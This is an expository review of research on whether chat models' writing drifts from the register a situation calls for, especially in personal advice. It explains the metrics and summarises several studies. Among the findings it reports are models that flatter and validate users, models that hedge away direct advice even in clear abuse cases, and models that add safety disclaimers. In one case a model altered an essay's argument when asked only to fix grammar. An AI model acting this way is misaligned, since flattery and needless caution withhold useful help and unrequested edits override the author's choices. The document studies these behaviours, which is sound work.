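A model's average score is evidence of drift only when compared with something else, most simply the average for human texts written in the same situation. But human texts vary more on some dimensions than on others, so a two-point gap between the averages might be large on one dimension and trivial on another.

Milička and colleagues handle this by comparing each text with itself. They split human texts in two and gave the first 500 words to a model to continue. The second part of the human text then served as the standard for the model's continuation. For each dimension *d*, their normalised shift is

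*b*(*d*) = average of (human second part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

The standard error estimates how much an average would vary from one sample of texts to another. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the texts. A positive shift means the human texts scored higher. If human continuations scored 2 points higher than a model's on the first dimension, and the standard error was 0.5, the shift would be 2 / 0.5 = 4.

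The human comparison matters because people's register also shifts within a text. In the English texts, the second parts scored about 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first parts, which means the writing became more informational. Comparing the model's output with the opening of the text would have wrongly attributed some of this ordinary change to the model.

Milička and colleagues combine the six shifts into one number per model by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A model with shifts of 3 and −4 on two dimensions and no shift on the others would have a total of 5. So would a model with shifts of −3 and 4, even though its texts would have moved in the opposite direction. The total can therefore rank models by how far they drift, but it can't show whether any of them drifts toward institutional language.

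The normalised shift also grows with the number of texts, because the standard error shrinks. A study with four times as many texts would report roughly twice the shift for the same model. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same texts, but a shift of 20 in one study is not necessarily larger than a shift of 10 in another. A shift of 20 also does not mean that a reader would find the text 20 times as odd.

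Nieth and colleagues use a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole collections of texts instead of their averages. Each text becomes a list of 67 numbers, one for each feature, standardised against human texts of the same register. The squared discrepancy between a human collection *X* and a model's collection *Y* is

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

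Here *k* is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. The first average covers all pairs of human texts, the second all pairs of model texts, and the third all mixed pairs. If human and model texts are as similar to each other as they are to texts from the same source, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero.

The kernel in this case is a radial basis function, usually written as

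*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² ÷ 2σ²)

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the two lists of features. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls toward 0 as the texts get further apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Nieth and colleagues set it from the median distance between pairs of human texts in the register, which is a common rule of thumb.

MMD can detect differences that an average hides. Suppose half of a group write very chatty replies, scoring 1 on some feature, and the other half write very dry ones, scoring −1. A model whose replies all score 0 has the same average, so its normalised shift is zero. With σ set to 1, however, the squared MMD is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. This matters for advice because a model could match people's average bluntness while never being as blunt or as gentle as some of them are.

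A score of 0.35 is hard to interpret on its own, so Nieth and colleagues also measure how much human writing varies between samples. They repeatedly draw two separate samples from the human corpus, calculate the discrepancy between them, and find the range that contains 95 percent of the results. With 600 texts in each sample, the upper end of this range was about 0.0025 for every register they tested. A model that scores above this differs from the human corpus more than two human samples usually differ from each other. Such a score shows only that the difference is larger than sampling error, so a large enough study could detect a difference that no reader would notice.

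MMD doesn't show what the difference consists of, so Nieth's team also examines the six dimensions and the individual features. Both measures also depend on the human texts chosen for comparison. None of Nieth's five corpora consists of personal advice. The closest is probably wikiHow, a site of step-by-step instructions. For the brother question, a researcher could use forum replies, letters from a newspaper's advice columnist or transcripts of counselling, and a model's output might differ greatly from one of these and hardly at all from another. Neither formula determines which corpus to use, so the researcher has to decide which register the situation calls for.

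### Continuing a text or responding to a situation

Results also depend on how researchers prompt the model to write. Nieth and colleagues distinguish explicit conditioning, in which the model continues a passage in the target register, from implicit conditioning, in which the prompt only describes the situation. Milička and colleagues used the explicit method. Nieth and colleagues used the implicit one, asking models for a conversation based on facts such as the speakers' ages, occupations, relationship, location and topic. Each prompt described a different situation.

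Asking a model to continue 500 words of blunt forum talk tests whether it can write in a register. The pronouns, sentence lengths and swearing are already on the page, so the model only has to keep going in the same style. Implicit conditioning tests whether the model uses the register when it has to work out the appropriate language for itself. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

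Nieth's team also tried adding up to three human examples to the prompt. They still count this as implicit conditioning because the examples come from other situations, so the model has to apply the register to a new situation. The distinction between implicit and explicit conditioning is a little blurred here, since the examples do show the model the right grammar.

Asking a chatbot about a brother is close to implicit conditioning. The message has its own register, but it is a request for help, and a good reply would not simply continue it. Implicit tests are therefore the better guide to everyday use. They are also somewhat artificial, because Nieth's prompts set a minimum of 400 words, while a friend might reply in 30. Telling a model to write at length may push it toward explanation, however it usually writes.

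Explicit conditioning is more useful for finding out where drift comes from, because it lets researchers compare base models with chat models. But Milička and colleagues found that chat models tended to treat the passage as a task, summarising it or answering questions in it. The researchers had to add an instruction to continue "in the same manner and style", which the base models didn't need. That instruction could explain part of any difference between the two kinds of model.

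### What the grammar misses

Two more invented replies to the letter about the brother show the main limitation of all these counts:

> I think your brother's still ashamed. If you don't hear back by Friday, you should drive to his house.

> I think your grief's still raw. If you don't feel better by Friday, you should talk to a counsellor.

Both replies have 19 words and score the same on the six features used above: one first-person pronoun, three second-person pronouns, two contractions, three nouns, two prepositions and the same number of present-tense verbs. But the first presents the brother's shame as the problem and a visit as the remedy, while the second presents the writer's grief as the problem and counselling as the remedy. Adding the remaining features would make little difference, since *brother* and *grief* are both nouns.

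Sentences that give the same advice can differ in register. "Referral to a counsellor is recommended" is more informational and more impersonal than "You should see a counsellor."

The problem extends beyond advice. A sales page can praise a mattress without any of the usual grammatical signs of opinion, and Biber and Zhang (2018) called their study of persuasive web pages *Expressing evaluation without grammatical stance*. The 67 features also leave out headings and bullet points, although a numbered action plan looks more like a company memo than the same sentences would in a paragraph.

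Researchers can get closer to measuring framing by counting words from a list, as van Nuenen did for therapeutic language. Such lists take little effort to use and anyone can inspect them, but the counts ignore how the words are used. *Boundaries*, for example, could refer to property lines. The forum comment "that's gaslighting, leave him" scores as therapeutic, though few counsellors would give that advice outright, while "See someone about this" recommends therapy and doesn't score. A chatbot may also repeat a word from the user's message, so a fair count should separate the words it introduced from those it repeated.

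A count of hedges, such as *maybe*, *might* and *sort of*, is meant to measure caution, but it treats different uses of a word alike. "He might be embarrassed" is a guess about another person, "you might ring him" is a polite instruction, and "this might not apply to you" protects the writer. On Biber's first dimension, hedges and verbs like *might* move a text's score toward the involved end because they are common in conversation. An answer hedged for legal reasons could therefore score as more conversational.

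Directives, which tell someone to do something, are hard to count for a similar reason. A program can find imperatives and phrases with *should*, but people often give instructions in other forms, such as the question "Have you thought about calling him?" Some imperatives, such as "Take care", have hardly any content. Even a perfect count would show only how often an answer gives instructions, not whether they are to call the brother or to keep a journal.

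Human coders can read for meaning, so a researcher might ask them to identify each of Entman's elements in every answer. The usual check is whether two coders working separately assign the same labels. Raw agreement can overstate their reliability, because some of it happens by chance. If two coders each label 80 percent of answers "therapeutic", they would agree 68 percent of the time even if they labelled at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders actually agreed on 80 percent of the answers, kappa would be only (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

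High agreement doesn't prove that coders are measuring the right thing. Van Nuenen's two readers always agreed, but only on the pairs where both saw a clear difference. The readers may also share assumptions, for example that calm and tidy prose is therapeutic. Coders can often guess which answer came from a chatbot, and their expectations of chatbots could then affect how they judge its framing. Rewriting all the answers in a similar style would hide the source, but it would also remove the register under study.

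The cheapest way to apply a detailed coding scheme to thousands of answers is to use another language model. A model judge can recognise "see someone about this" as a referral, which a word list can't. But the judge learned from much the same kinds of text, and perhaps the same kinds of preference, as the models it is judging. If counselling language is its default, it may treat that language as neutral and detect a frame only in blunt answers. Two model judges could both make this mistake and still agree almost perfectly, so their codes need to be compared with people's, specifically on personal advice. The comparison should include cases where register and framing don't match, such as "mate, see a counsellor", because a judge that relies on tone will still get the ordinary cases right.

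## Do chat models drift from the register a situation calls for?

Researchers have compared chat models with people on conversation, news, fiction, student essays and several other kinds of writing, and the models' grammar nearly always differs from people's. The models usually use more nouns and longer words, and often fewer pronouns. The hypothesis predicts this for a model that drifts toward leaflets, but a drift toward encyclopedia entries would look much the same. Most of the models tested are also fairly old, and almost none of the texts are advice.

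### Seven models and five registers

Nieth and colleagues tested seven open chat models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote 600 texts in each of five registers, working from a description of the situation. The human texts all predate the release of ChatGPT, so they should contain very little machine writing.

None of the 35 combinations of model and register fell within the normal range for samples of human text. A simple classifier was also trained for each register to separate human from machine texts using only Biber's 67 features, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

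| Register | Human texts | Closest models | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Recordings of everyday British talk | Qwen | 98.8% |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen | 95.4% |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Apertus | 95.1% |
| Fiction | Stories from a Reddit writing forum | Qwen | 92.3% |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus | 92.0% |

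The Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, beat 70-billion-parameter models in three of the five registers, so size did not determine the ranking.

Conversation was among the hardest registers for the models. All seven wrote dialogue that was less involved than real speech, with more nouns and more phrases like "the manner in which he was told", which people rarely say aloud. However, the models were writing a script for several speakers, while the human texts were transcripts of real conversations. Scripts written by people would probably differ from the transcripts too. The researchers also started each answer for the model with the words "Certainly, here is my answer", which is unlike the start of a casual conversation. We can therefore infer little from this result about how a chatbot talks to its own user.

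The models used longer words than people did in all five registers, and more nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "withdrawal" from "withdraw") in every setting except the Qwen models' fiction. Nominalisations could plausibly affect framing because they let a writer leave out the person involved, as when "your brother has withdrawn" becomes "withdrawal is common after a bereavement". The study did not test this.

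Of the five kinds of text, wikiHow articles are the closest to advice. The human-written articles scored higher than the models' on overt persuasion, the dimension that includes words like *should* and *will*. This may mean that the models recommend things less forcefully than people do, but the score doesn't count imperatives, which are common in instructions.

The drift was not always toward denser prose. In academic introductions, the models used fewer ordinary nouns than researchers do, and all except Apertus wrote more narratively. So part of what Nieth's team found looks like a blurring of registers, in which the models' conversation is too much like writing and their academic writing is not specialised enough.

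### What a different prompt changes

Users can ask for a different tone, so it matters how much the drift depends on the prompt. Nieth's team added human examples to some prompts, but these usually helped only a little. The main exception was the smaller Llama model, which came much closer to people in fiction and news. In conversation, that model did better with one example than with two or three. The team also tested four other versions of the conversation prompt, varying its order, tone and phrasing. This changed the models' distances from human speech somewhat, but not their ranking.

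*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies Biber's features to RAID, a large existing dataset for testing detectors of machine-written text. The study analyses about 468,000 texts by people and 11 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in eight genres: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. The models received little more than a title. The dataset also covers four decoding strategies for choosing each next token. The model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, each with or without a penalty for repetition.

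The models overused nominalisations and relative clauses like "the dog that bit me", and the chat models overused them most. Reinhart and colleagues had found the same overuse in 2025 under very different conditions, when they gave other models a passage of human text and told them to continue in its style. Rallapalli and colleagues conclude that the main features of machine writing persist across prompts. That is reasonable, but it comes from comparing two studies with mostly different models, not from an experiment that changed only the prompt. Decoding strategy generally mattered less than the choice of model.

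Neither study tried the kind of instruction an annoyed user would give, such as "be blunt and stop sounding like a leaflet". More detailed instructions can make a big difference. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, discuss an experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. The experimenters had tried many prompts before choosing one that told the model to act like a young person who uses slang and makes spelling mistakes. Dentella's team calls this "stimulus-hacking", by analogy with running analyses until one gives the desired result. The criticism is fair if the test is whether a model adapts by itself, but a user who wants a blunt answer can try several prompts. The evidence for drift therefore concerns models' default behavior more than their capabilities.

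### Adapting, but not far enough

There is strong evidence that chat models change register from one genre to another. When Rallapalli's team averaged the features for each combination of genre and writer, the averages grouped mainly by genre. For example, a model's recipes were more like human recipes than like the same model's poems.

In one study, ChatGPT-3.5 changed its use of function words between essays and encyclopedia entries less than people did. Dentella and colleagues compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts on the same topics generated by ChatGPT-3.5 in November 2023. They first looked for the main patterns in how the rates of 27 very common function words, such as *the*, *not* and *they*, vary together. On the strongest pattern, the human essays clearly differed from the human entries. ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable from each other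 on this pattern when the prompts asked for 1,000 words and, for the essays, told the model to pretend to be a college student. With plainer prompts they differed, but less than the human texts did. The prompts varied in both length and role, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

In an analysis of grammatical features, ChatGPT's essays and entries both resembled human Wikipedia entries in information density, so the drift was mainly in the essays. ChatGPT's texts also used unusually many nouns and adjectives. Of their 50 most frequent words, 18 were content words such as *ethical*, *individuals* and *challenges*, compared with two in the human texts, *people* and *other*.

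These results are compatible with the RAID study. Poems and recipes are so different that a model that only partly adjusted its register would still write them differently, while an essay and an encyclopedia entry are both expository prose. A leaflet about grief and a friend's letter about grief are probably more like the essay and the encyclopedia entry. They can share a topic, a language and a length, and differ mainly in who is writing to whom.

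*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) gives a more practical example of the same fault. It compares 100 human and 100 ChatGPT texts from journal articles and textbooks in biology and history. ChatGPT did moderately well on journal articles, but its biology textbook excerpts often had the dense, technical style of research papers. The topic was roughly right, but the style did not suit textbook readers, who are still learning the subject.

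### Edits that change the argument

The clearest cases of drift come from editing, where the author has already chosen a register. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared their revisions with the students'.

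| Change from the first draft | Students' revisions | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40–60% | Down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57–90% | Up 40–87% |

The instruction to make minimal edits had surprisingly little effect. The models were probably not just following the experts' comments, some of which were about claims and evidence. The students had the same comments, and the models changed emotional language more when the researchers left the comments out.

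Sometimes the edits changed what an essay argued. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to a control group that wrote without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all for writing, and 27 had it generate much of their text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than in the control group, a relative increase equivalent to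 a rise from 30 percent to about 51 percent. The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and argued more from statistics and expert opinion.

This is the best general evidence that register and stance can change together, perhaps because an essay that leaves out the writer's own experience with money loses one of the main reasons for taking a side. But the trial does not show that the model caused the neutrality. Participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Only access to the model was randomized, and the 68.9 percent does not come from comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. In addition, another language model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral.

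Light users' essays resembled those of the control group. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else. Edits to the essays about self-driving technology tended to move them toward supporting it, so neutrality is not the only possible result.

The pronoun figures are not a reliable guide to answers that a chatbot writes from scratch. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 40,000 generated texts with 273,000 edited ones. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, by about two standard deviations, while edited texts showed only a small increase. A change in lexical density, the proportion of content words, was the best sign of editing but was of little use for identifying generated text. A chatbot may therefore drift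 differently when it polishes someone's message to a brother than when it advises them on what to do about him.

### Models that come close, and models that differ

Some models write more like people than others. In Shan and colleagues' study, a classifier correctly identified more than 90 percent of the texts from each of seven models, but only 79 percent of those from the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared reviews by six models with reviews by people. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the human reviews, followed by Claude Opus, and four of the six models produced about as wide a range of styles as people did. The comparison relies on a two-dimensional map of the texts, which is better at showing which texts are neighbours than how far apart two groups are. Still, the results suggest that at least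 some models can vary their writing when asked to imitate particular people.

Nieth's results on variety are also mixed. The models' texts varied less than human texts in four registers, which is consistent with each model defaulting to one style, but they varied more in conversation. Some of the models' scripts may have resembled speech and others essays with speakers' names attached, while the human conversations were all recordings of real speech. Whatever the reason, a model that always wrote in the same leaflet style would not produce more varied conversations than humans do.

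The models also differ from each other, sometimes widely. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave newer models essay prompts that other researchers had used in 2024. The older models favoured words like *individuals*, *significant* and *promote*, while the newer ones favoured *because*, *not* and *but*. Rudnicka and Juzek interpret this as a shift from a formal, hedged style to a more direct one. In essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30.6 contractions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Biber's reference corpus averages 13.5. Contractions were also among the features that the RAID models overused most.

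A model that uses informal grammar, such as the contractions *don't* and *it's*, can still have institutional habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 also opened the highest share of essays with a safety disclaimer, at 46 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

### Models from the second half of 2026

No study using Biber's full set of features seems to cover a model released since July 2026, but two studies of other aspects of style do.

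*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The models held conversations with a simulated user, fixed software and wrote essays. The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading, such as long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and words that depend on other words far away in the sentence. All nine models used more rare word pairs than people did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In conversation, most of the models also used more long strings of nouns than people did.

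The human standard for conversation was film and television subtitles, which are short by design, so any chatbot's paragraphs would look dense beside them. A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. The difficult features mostly became rarer, so the models could have said the same thing more simply. Translation would simplify anyone's prose somewhat, but it had little effect on the text of the older Llama models.

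Stacked nouns fit the earlier findings about dense prose. A phrase like "the conversation that eats its own tail" does not, because no clinic, agency or personnel department writes like that. If newer models are drifting toward compressed, slightly showy phrases, they are moving away from ordinary speech, but not toward the registers in the hypothesis. The trend may not last, since Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

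In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify the writers of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right company for 99.8 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the detectors' explanations of their answers, GPT models hedge and spell out what they are not claiming, Claude models treat opposing views charitably, and Gemini models pile up intensifiers and clichés. The GPT style sounds fairly institutional, but a recognisable style is not necessarily the wrong register. Fable 5.2 also identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, and those reviewers were presumably writing in the register of peer review.

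### Does an assistant need to write like a person?

Nearly all these studies use human frequencies as the standard, but a written assistant arguably has no need to match them. Biber and Conrad's principle that the situation shapes the language supports this objection. A chatbot has no family or life experiences of its own to mention, and it does not need the *well* and *anyway* that give speakers time to plan their sentences. It is writing to a stranger who may have just revealed something very private, which is a new situation with no established register to drift from.

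Nieth and colleagues argue that text with the wrong frequencies will seem unnatural to readers and may fail in its purpose. But they did not ask any readers, and they acknowledge that the texts closest to human writing are not guaranteed to be fluent, correct or convincing. Human baselines can also be odd choices, since few people would want a chatbot to write like the average student. Rudnicka and Juzek note that many studies say very little about who wrote their human texts.

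The work of Clark and colleagues suggests ease of reading as another standard. Its advantage is that a model could do better than people, who also write hard-to-read texts such as contracts and tax forms. The team inferred difficulty from earlier experiments and did not time anyone reading these texts, but that would be simple to do. Ease of reading is not enough for advice, though. A good clinic leaflet is very easy to read, so the four-sentence leaflet answer about grief would pass, but the person asking would still not know whether to ring the brother.

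The objection largely undermines the comparison with recorded conversation, since people don't want an assistant that hesitates and repeats itself. It weakens the finding about biology textbooks much less, because learners need a simpler explanation whoever writes it. It hardly weakens the finding about edited essays, because the students had already chosen their own words and the instruction was to change as few of them as possible.

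The objection also applies to only some of the missing pronouns. A chatbot has good reason to say *I* less often than a friend would, but not to avoid *you* and *he* in an answer about the user's brother. Counting all pronouns together hides this difference. It would be fairer to compare chatbot advice with written replies from people who had read the user's letter and wanted to help, but none of these studies includes such replies.

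## Do models answer personal questions in therapeutic, institutional or corporate language?

Van Nuenen compared chat models' answers with thousands of replies from Reddit's relationship forum, where people read someone's post and write back to help. The register studies lack replies of this kind. The models used therapeutic terms two to five times as often as the forum's most popular commenters, even on posts about money. Most of the evidence on institutional language comes from questions about mental health, where a referral may be the right response. There is hardly any evidence on corporate language.

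### Two answers to each post

Van Nuenen took posts from October 2025 to January 2026 and kept the 11,565 that had at least one reply of 200 or more characters with a score of at least five. The highest-voted such reply to each post served as the human answer. Four chat models then answered the same posts: Mistral's Ministral 8B, DeepSeek v3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All four are small or low-cost models, much less capable than the best available. They received only the text of the post, with no instructions, so their answers show their default behaviour.

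Most of the results come from word lists.

| Measure | Forum | Range of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic terms per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |
| Words like *definitely*, as a share of these and hedges | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| *Should*, *must* and similar, as a share of these and *might*, *could* and similar | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| "Leave" words, as a share of "leave" and "stay" words | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
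| Action language to validation language | 5:1 | 0.2:1 to 0.4:1 |

Action language gives someone permission to do something, as in "you can leave" or "you don't have to stay". Validation language covers sympathy and general statements such as "you deserve better". The forum contained five action phrases for every validating one, while the models averaged about one to four.

Models and forum members often noticed the same things and used terms like "red flag" and "manipulative" at similar rates, but they gave different advice. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. In the top reply, a forum member called this controlling, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life, and ended with "Start making an exit plan." GPT-4.1-nano described a "really challenging dynamic" and suggested an open conversation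 about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling. In Entman's terms, the forum member presented the husband's conduct as the problem and leaving as the remedy, while GPT-4.1-nano placed the problem in the relationship and left the woman to manage it.

### A sum becomes a boundary

The framing changes most clearly in the question about sharing rent with a partner who earns more. The forum advised splitting the rent in proportion to income, which comes to 60/40 if he makes 50 percent more. A model replied that it was important to "honor your own boundaries around financial security" while staying open to his perspective. That sentence doesn't help anyone work out what to pay. The forum treated the problem as a bill to divide between two people with unequal pay, while the model's reply framed it as a matter of how they feel about money, to be resolved by understanding each other.

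Cases like this are better evidence of drift than a high average. A model could average 11 therapeutic terms per 1,000 tokens, more than the forum does, and still match its register to the situation by writing like a counsellor about heartbreak and like an accountant about rent. A better test of drift is whether a writer's language changes with the situation. This test is also fairer because it compares each writer's answers across topics, so a blunt forum and a gentle model could both pass.

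Van Nuenen measured how much the use of therapeutic terms varied by topic with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across topics divided by the mean. It was 0.99 for the forum and 0.39 for the models. Forum members hardly used therapeutic terms on practical topics and used many on some emotional ones, whereas the models used them on every topic.

The two coefficients exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because each is a standard deviation divided by a mean, and the models' mean is larger. If the overall rates roughly match the means, the standard deviation is about 2.4 terms per 1,000 tokens for the forum (0.99 × 2.4) and 2.9 for the models (0.39 × 7.5). So the models' use of these terms probably varied by topic about as much as people's did. But people used almost none of them when the subject was rent, while the models' rate never fell that low, so words like "boundaries"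 appeared even in answers about bills.

### Posts on which the forum agrees

On 153 posts, at least 70 percent of the substantial replies used the language of leaving. Van Nuenen describes these posts as cases of clear abuse, discovered infidelity and threats to safety. The top replies had a leave ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for Gemini, 0.56 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.34 for Ministral. These ratios are shares of words, so an answer that contains "communicate" three times and "leave" once scores 0.25, even if its conclusion is to leave.

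All four models had leave ratios 40 to 70 percent higher on these posts than on the full set, and the forum's ratio was 50 percent higher. In proportion, the models responded to the seriousness of the case about as strongly as people did, but from a much lower starting point. This doesn't quite fit van Nuenen's interpretation that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the case. The gap in points would widen even if a model always recommended leaving half as often as the forum did. A large gap was also likely because posts qualified only if people had agreed on leaving.

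Another subset, the 891 posts that all four models sorted into categories involving harm, avoids that last problem. On these posts the forum's leave ratio was 0.64 and the models' was 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the models on posts where none of them chose a harm category. Even when a model labelled a post as something like "controlling behaviour", its advice leaned less toward leaving than people's did. This is the best support for van Nuenen's central claim, that models recognise harm without authorising anyone to act on it. The paper also reports 28 times as much therapeutic framing from the models as from the forum on these posts. That is hard to reconcile with an overall ratio of two to five, unless the higher figure counts terms per answer and the models' answers are much longer.

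The models also differ a good deal from each other, with DeepSeek generally the closest to the forum and GPT-4.1-nano the furthest from it. One woman described a boyfriend who expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his apartment, and who told her he could just hire a chef. DeepSeek compared his view of relationships to a spreadsheet and ended its answer with "RUN." GPT-4.1-nano thanked her for her honesty and detail, then produced an analysis in seven numbered subsections.

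### Asked to write like the forum

For 500 posts, van Nuenen also told the models to respond as a commenter on the forum would. The instruction named a register but gave no example of it, so this was still implicit conditioning. The gap between models and forum shrank by 48 percent for hedging and by 38 percent for advice to leave, but the permission gap, which compares action language with validation language, grew by 77 percent.

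Part of the drift is therefore a default that users can change, at least with some models. Under this instruction, DeepSeek wrote "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging with phrases like "I totally get where you're coming from". If a small model can write bluntly when asked, lack of ability doesn't explain its default register, but this result doesn't show what does.

Van Nuenen concludes from the growing permission gap that authorising action is the hardest part of the forum's register to bring out. The measure may not support so strong a conclusion. Its list of action phrases includes "you can leave" and "you're allowed to" but no plain commands, so "DUMP HER" doesn't count towards action, while casual sympathy does count towards validation. A model that picked up both the forum's slang and its bluntness could therefore score further from the forum on this measure, because its commands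 wouldn't count.

### Is the forum a fair standard?

The forum's voters, who reward certainty, hear only one side of the story. They are most certain when a post fits a familiar pattern. Controlling behaviour accounts for 28 percent of high-consensus posts but only 8 percent of all posts. Family conflicts and cultural differences seldom produce agreement, and a letter about a brother who has stopped calling probably wouldn't either. Van Nuenen therefore treats the forum as an extreme case that makes differences easy to see, not as a model of good advice.

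The word lists also undercount the forum's therapeutic vocabulary. "Gaslighting", "narcissist" and "toxic" are on a separate list of warning signs and don't count as therapeutic terms. People and models used words from that list at similar rates, so adding it to the therapeutic list would make the ratio between their rates smaller. Other words can be miscounted. "Run" and "separate" count as leaving, even when the writer means running errands or separate bank accounts, and "communicate" counts as staying, even in "communicate that it's over".

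Van Nuenen's two readers still support the broad contrast, since they judged the model's answer more therapeutic in 96 percent of their 50 pairs. But the pairs all came from topics such as infidelity, controlling behaviour and breaking up, so nobody has checked the word list on practical questions such as rent.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the ELEPHANT tests, found a similar result with a different group of people. It compared eight models' answers to 3,027 personal questions with human answers. The questions and human answers came from earlier studies of advice, one of which had compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled the answers, and its labels mostly agreed with those of three human annotators.

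| Type of answer | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the writer's emotions | 22% | 76% |
| Uses indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only coping or thinking | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the writer's assumptions | 60% | 90% |

The third row is the most useful for framing because it concerns the remedy. An answer falls into this category if nothing it suggests would change the writer's circumstances, as when it offers only deep breathing to someone in a bad relationship. The models' advice was also closer in meaning than people's advice to four sets of stock phrases, about self-care, professional help, talking openly and mindfulness. All eight models are now old, and many of the human advisers were probably strangers online, like the members of the relationship forum. But the forum's voting system can't fully explain the difference if it also appears in these results.

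Cheng and colleagues also tried changing the answers with instructions. They could make GPT-4o less validating and less indirect fairly easily, but had more trouble getting advice that went beyond coping without making the answers worse. Together with the forum instruction, this suggests that users can change a model's wording more easily than the remedy it recommends.

### Peer support without the peers

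In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) compared AI responses with human replies from a gentler part of Reddit. They collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 replies from 55 mental health forums, then gave the posts to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Their main results are for GPT-4-Turbo, and the other two models showed similar trends.

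Relative to length, GPT-4-Turbo's replies used about three times as many health words as the human replies. They used 70 percent fewer words like *I* and *me*, 62 percent fewer words about the past and 90 percent fewer angry words. They also scored higher on automatic measures of formality, politeness and empathy. Topic alone can't explain the threefold difference in health words, because the model and the human peers were answering the same posts, from forums about conditions such as depression and anxiety.

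A chatbot can be expected to say *I* less often than a person, which explains some of the gap, but words for friends were also 58 percent rarer, even though a chatbot can discuss the user's friends. The researchers read a sample of 50 posts with their replies and found that forum members often gave advice by telling the story of their own illness. The models gave much the same guidance from post to post, such as consulting a therapist or joining a support group. When someone asked about experiences with the antidepressant Lexapro, one member said it hadn't worked and another said it had stopped her hot flashes. The model answered questions like this by saying that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and then listed benefits and side effects.

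The comparison includes follow-up questions and general comments, which makes the human replies look somewhat less like advice than they are. The researchers also didn't check whether the advice was accurate. The comparison's main contribution is to show that the difference from peer talk doesn't depend on using a forum where users tell people to leave their partners.

### Clinicians, or writing about therapy?

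If the models' register came from therapy, therapists should recognise it as their own. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, asked 17 licensed therapists to reply, as if by text message, to two fictional clients. One was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. The other was depressed and socially anxious, and later became suicidal. May 2024 versions of chatbots received the same scripted messages, and two researchers coded what each reply did.

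| Average per participant, both conversations | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
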